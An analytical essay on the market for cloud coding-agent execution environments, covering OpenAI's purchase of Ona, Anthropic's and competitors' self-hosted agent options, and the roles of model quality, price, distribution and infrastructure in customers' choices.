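Cursor, the coding tool that SpaceX bought, let companies run its cloud agents on their own infrastructure before OpenAI offered anything similar. The evidence is a post in which Coder asked OpenAI to follow Cursor's example. The post is dated 2 July but refers to the Ona announcement as happening "today," so its author probably wrote that part on 11 June. If so, Cursor's self-hosted agents were available by the day OpenAI announced the deal.

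GitHub announced its cloud agent on 19 May 2025, three days after OpenAI launched Codex Cloud. When a developer assigns a bug report to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, the agent works on a temporary machine from GitHub Actions, a service that many companies already use to test their code. Large companies often connect their own machines to GitHub Actions, and in October 2025 GitHub began letting the agent use them. This let companies run the agent inside their own networks without buying a new product.

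Google opened its cloud agent, Jules, to the public on 20 May 2025. Jules copies a repository to a virtual machine in Google's cloud and proposes a change for a person to review. Google later added another coding product, Antigravity, which Sacra lists among Claude Code's competitors.

Amazon entered the market later, with two products. In October 2025 it made AgentCore generally available. This service runs other companies' agents in isolated sessions of up to eight hours. In December Amazon previewed an autonomous version of Kiro, its coding agent, and said it could work for hours or days. OpenAI described long-running work in almost the same words when it announced the Ona purchase six months later.

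The dates for the companies that offer both kinds of environment show how quickly the idea spread:

| | Agents on the company's own machines | Agents on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| **GitHub** | May 2025 | October 2025 |
| **Cursor** | May 2025 | By June 2026 |
| **OpenAI** | May 2025 | May 2026 with Remote SSH; September 2026 with the Agents API |
| **Ona** | By September 2025 | By September 2025 |
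| **Anthropic** | October 2025 | May 2026 with Managed Agents |

Not all of these products create and delete the customer's machines automatically, as Ona's runner does.

### What Anthropic bought

Anthropic also bought a company that makes tools for programmers, Bun, in December 2025. Bun's software, which serves a different purpose from Ona's, runs JavaScript programs, installs their packages and runs their tests. Claude Code depends on Bun, so the purchase gave Anthropic control over a component it was already distributing to its users.

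Bun's nearest equivalent at OpenAI is Astral. Like Astral's tools, Bun helps an agent that already has a computer to work on, but it does not create that computer or place it inside a bank's network.

In July 2026, seven months after buying Bun, Anthropic still warned users that Bun had trouble downloading packages through the security proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions.

In February 2026 Anthropic bought Vercept, a startup working on AI that operates software by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. This is useful for office work in programs that agents can't use any other way. Such an agent also needs a computer, but Vercept contributed a way to control one.

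Anthropic added customer-supplied sandboxes to Managed Agents without making a purchase comparable to Ona.

### What decides which agent people use

#### Model quality

Customers move to new models quickly. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO* that models released in the six months before September produced more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. He concludes that Anthropic cannot easily slow its development of new models, because a competitor might then take its customers.

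The figure is weaker evidence about competition between companies, because a customer who moved from one Claude model to the next counts toward the 80% even if she never considered Codex. Some customers may also have moved because the newer model was cheaper.

Competition may help explain Anthropic's slower third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's models had gone through a rough patch in practical quality compared with its rivals'. He writes that users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions the data-retention rules for Claude Fable and a possible summer lull. This is one commentator's reading, but the timing of Codex's growth in July supports it.

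Ona's technology cannot have caused that growth, because most of it happened before the purchase closed on 10 August and all of it happened before OpenAI launched the new Codex Cloud. GPT-5.6, the free usage and the move into ChatGPT probably all contributed, but the public figures do not separate their effects.

#### Price

Customers also got more for their money during 2026. Anthropic said in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A job that used to cost $10 would now cost about $6, so customers would have to run about two-thirds more of these jobs for Anthropic to earn as much as before.

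OpenAI was cutting prices too. In September the programmer Simon Willison called the release of Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models "a new price war." According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that lower prices had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. Price cuts therefore explain only a small part of the slowdown in growth from 144%.

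A cheap model can be widely used without being used for the most valuable work. In mid-August, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, ranked third by amount of text processed on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that this ranking does not correspond directly to spending.

#### Habit and distribution

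Customers can switch providers fairly easily. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue depended on usage, and Franzen notes that much of its revenue came without long-term commitments. Sacra reports that companies often pay both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out.

Customers sometimes switch providers for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model or sandbox. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Spellbook did not want to fund a competitor.

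Individual users can switch even faster. On his way to OpenAI's conference on 29 September, Willison tried to build a tool for posting photographs with Codex Cloud on his phone, ran into problems, and finished it with Claude Code on the web (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*). This is only one person's experience, from before OpenAI announced the new version, but it shows how little tied a user with a small project to either service.

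Habit probably matters more for people choosing their first agent. OpenAI gave Codex a large audience by putting it inside ChatGPT, which more than a billion people used each week in August. Anthropic reaches many customers through companies they already buy from. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica. A bank that buys Claude through its existing Amazon contract can skip some of the negotiation needed with a new supplier.

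#### Infrastructure

The computing capacity to run models had a more visible effect in 2026 than the environments agents work in. When Codex traffic doubled in July, OpenAI rolled back an experimental setting and made its models run more efficiently, which gave each subscriber about 10% more capacity. Anthropic told investors that it had at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would supply. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at higher prices, which reduced its profit margin.

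Execution environments affect fewer customers, but for those customers they can determine which agent they choose. If the bank's rules forbid keeping its code on a coding company's machines, it will reject an agent that runs only there, however good or cheap the model is. Once several companies offer an acceptable environment, the bank can go back to comparing models and prices.

### The case that Ona closed a gap

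In June, OpenAI had no product that could create and manage environments inside a customer's cloud account. Anthropic, Cursor and GitHub each had an option for at least some of the companies that wanted to run agents on their own machines.

Ona gave OpenAI a finished product that its customers had already approved. It also had administrator policies and an exportable audit log, which meet a need that a sandbox alone does not. A sandbox can stop an agent from reaching a bank's payroll system, but after an accident the bank also wants to know who started the agent, which model it used and what rules applied at the time. This need is real, although Coder makes the argument to sell its own record-keeping.

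Anthropic's prospectus gives companies another reason to care about such controls. According to Franzen, Anthropic warned investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions could legally bind the organization using it, and that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous systems. A bank, for example, has a strong interest in limiting what an agent can reach if the agent can make binding commitments on the bank's behalf.

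Ona did not close the gap for everyone, because customers could install its runner only on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Coder also supports Microsoft's cloud and companies' own data centers. Around 40% of Coder's customers use something other than its most common arrangement on Amazon. The share Ona could not serve is smaller, since some of these customers may use Amazon in another way, or Google, but it probably includes some of the most cautious institutions, which keep their systems in their own buildings.

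### The case that these environments are becoming a commodity

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex Cloud now work on very similar machines. Both prepare a virtual machine in advance, save a copy of its disk, limit which sites it can reach and use a proxy to keep some credentials away from the agent. Developers who prefer to rent a machine elsewhere can choose from the ten providers in OpenAI's guide.

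Leads in this area also do not last long. Anthropic matched Codex's cloud service in five months, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's customer-supplied sandboxes in four. The low hourly price of Managed Agents suggests that Anthropic does not expect to make much of its money from the environment either.

The argument is stronger for the machine itself than for the work of getting it approved and connected inside a large company. The bank has to decide what the agent may reach, write access rules, connect its logs and persuade its security team, and most of that work isn't on any supplier's price list. A company that has done this once with Ona has good reason not to repeat it with another supplier.

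That advantage helps whoever controls the environment, and it helps Codex only if the environment favors Codex. Customers can install other agents on a Coder workspace, and presumably still on an Ona machine. An engineer at the bank could have Codex and Claude Code each convert the same 20 files of the login service and run the same tests against the private database, then compare the two pull requests. Ona now tells new users to start with Codex, which makes that comparison a little less likely.
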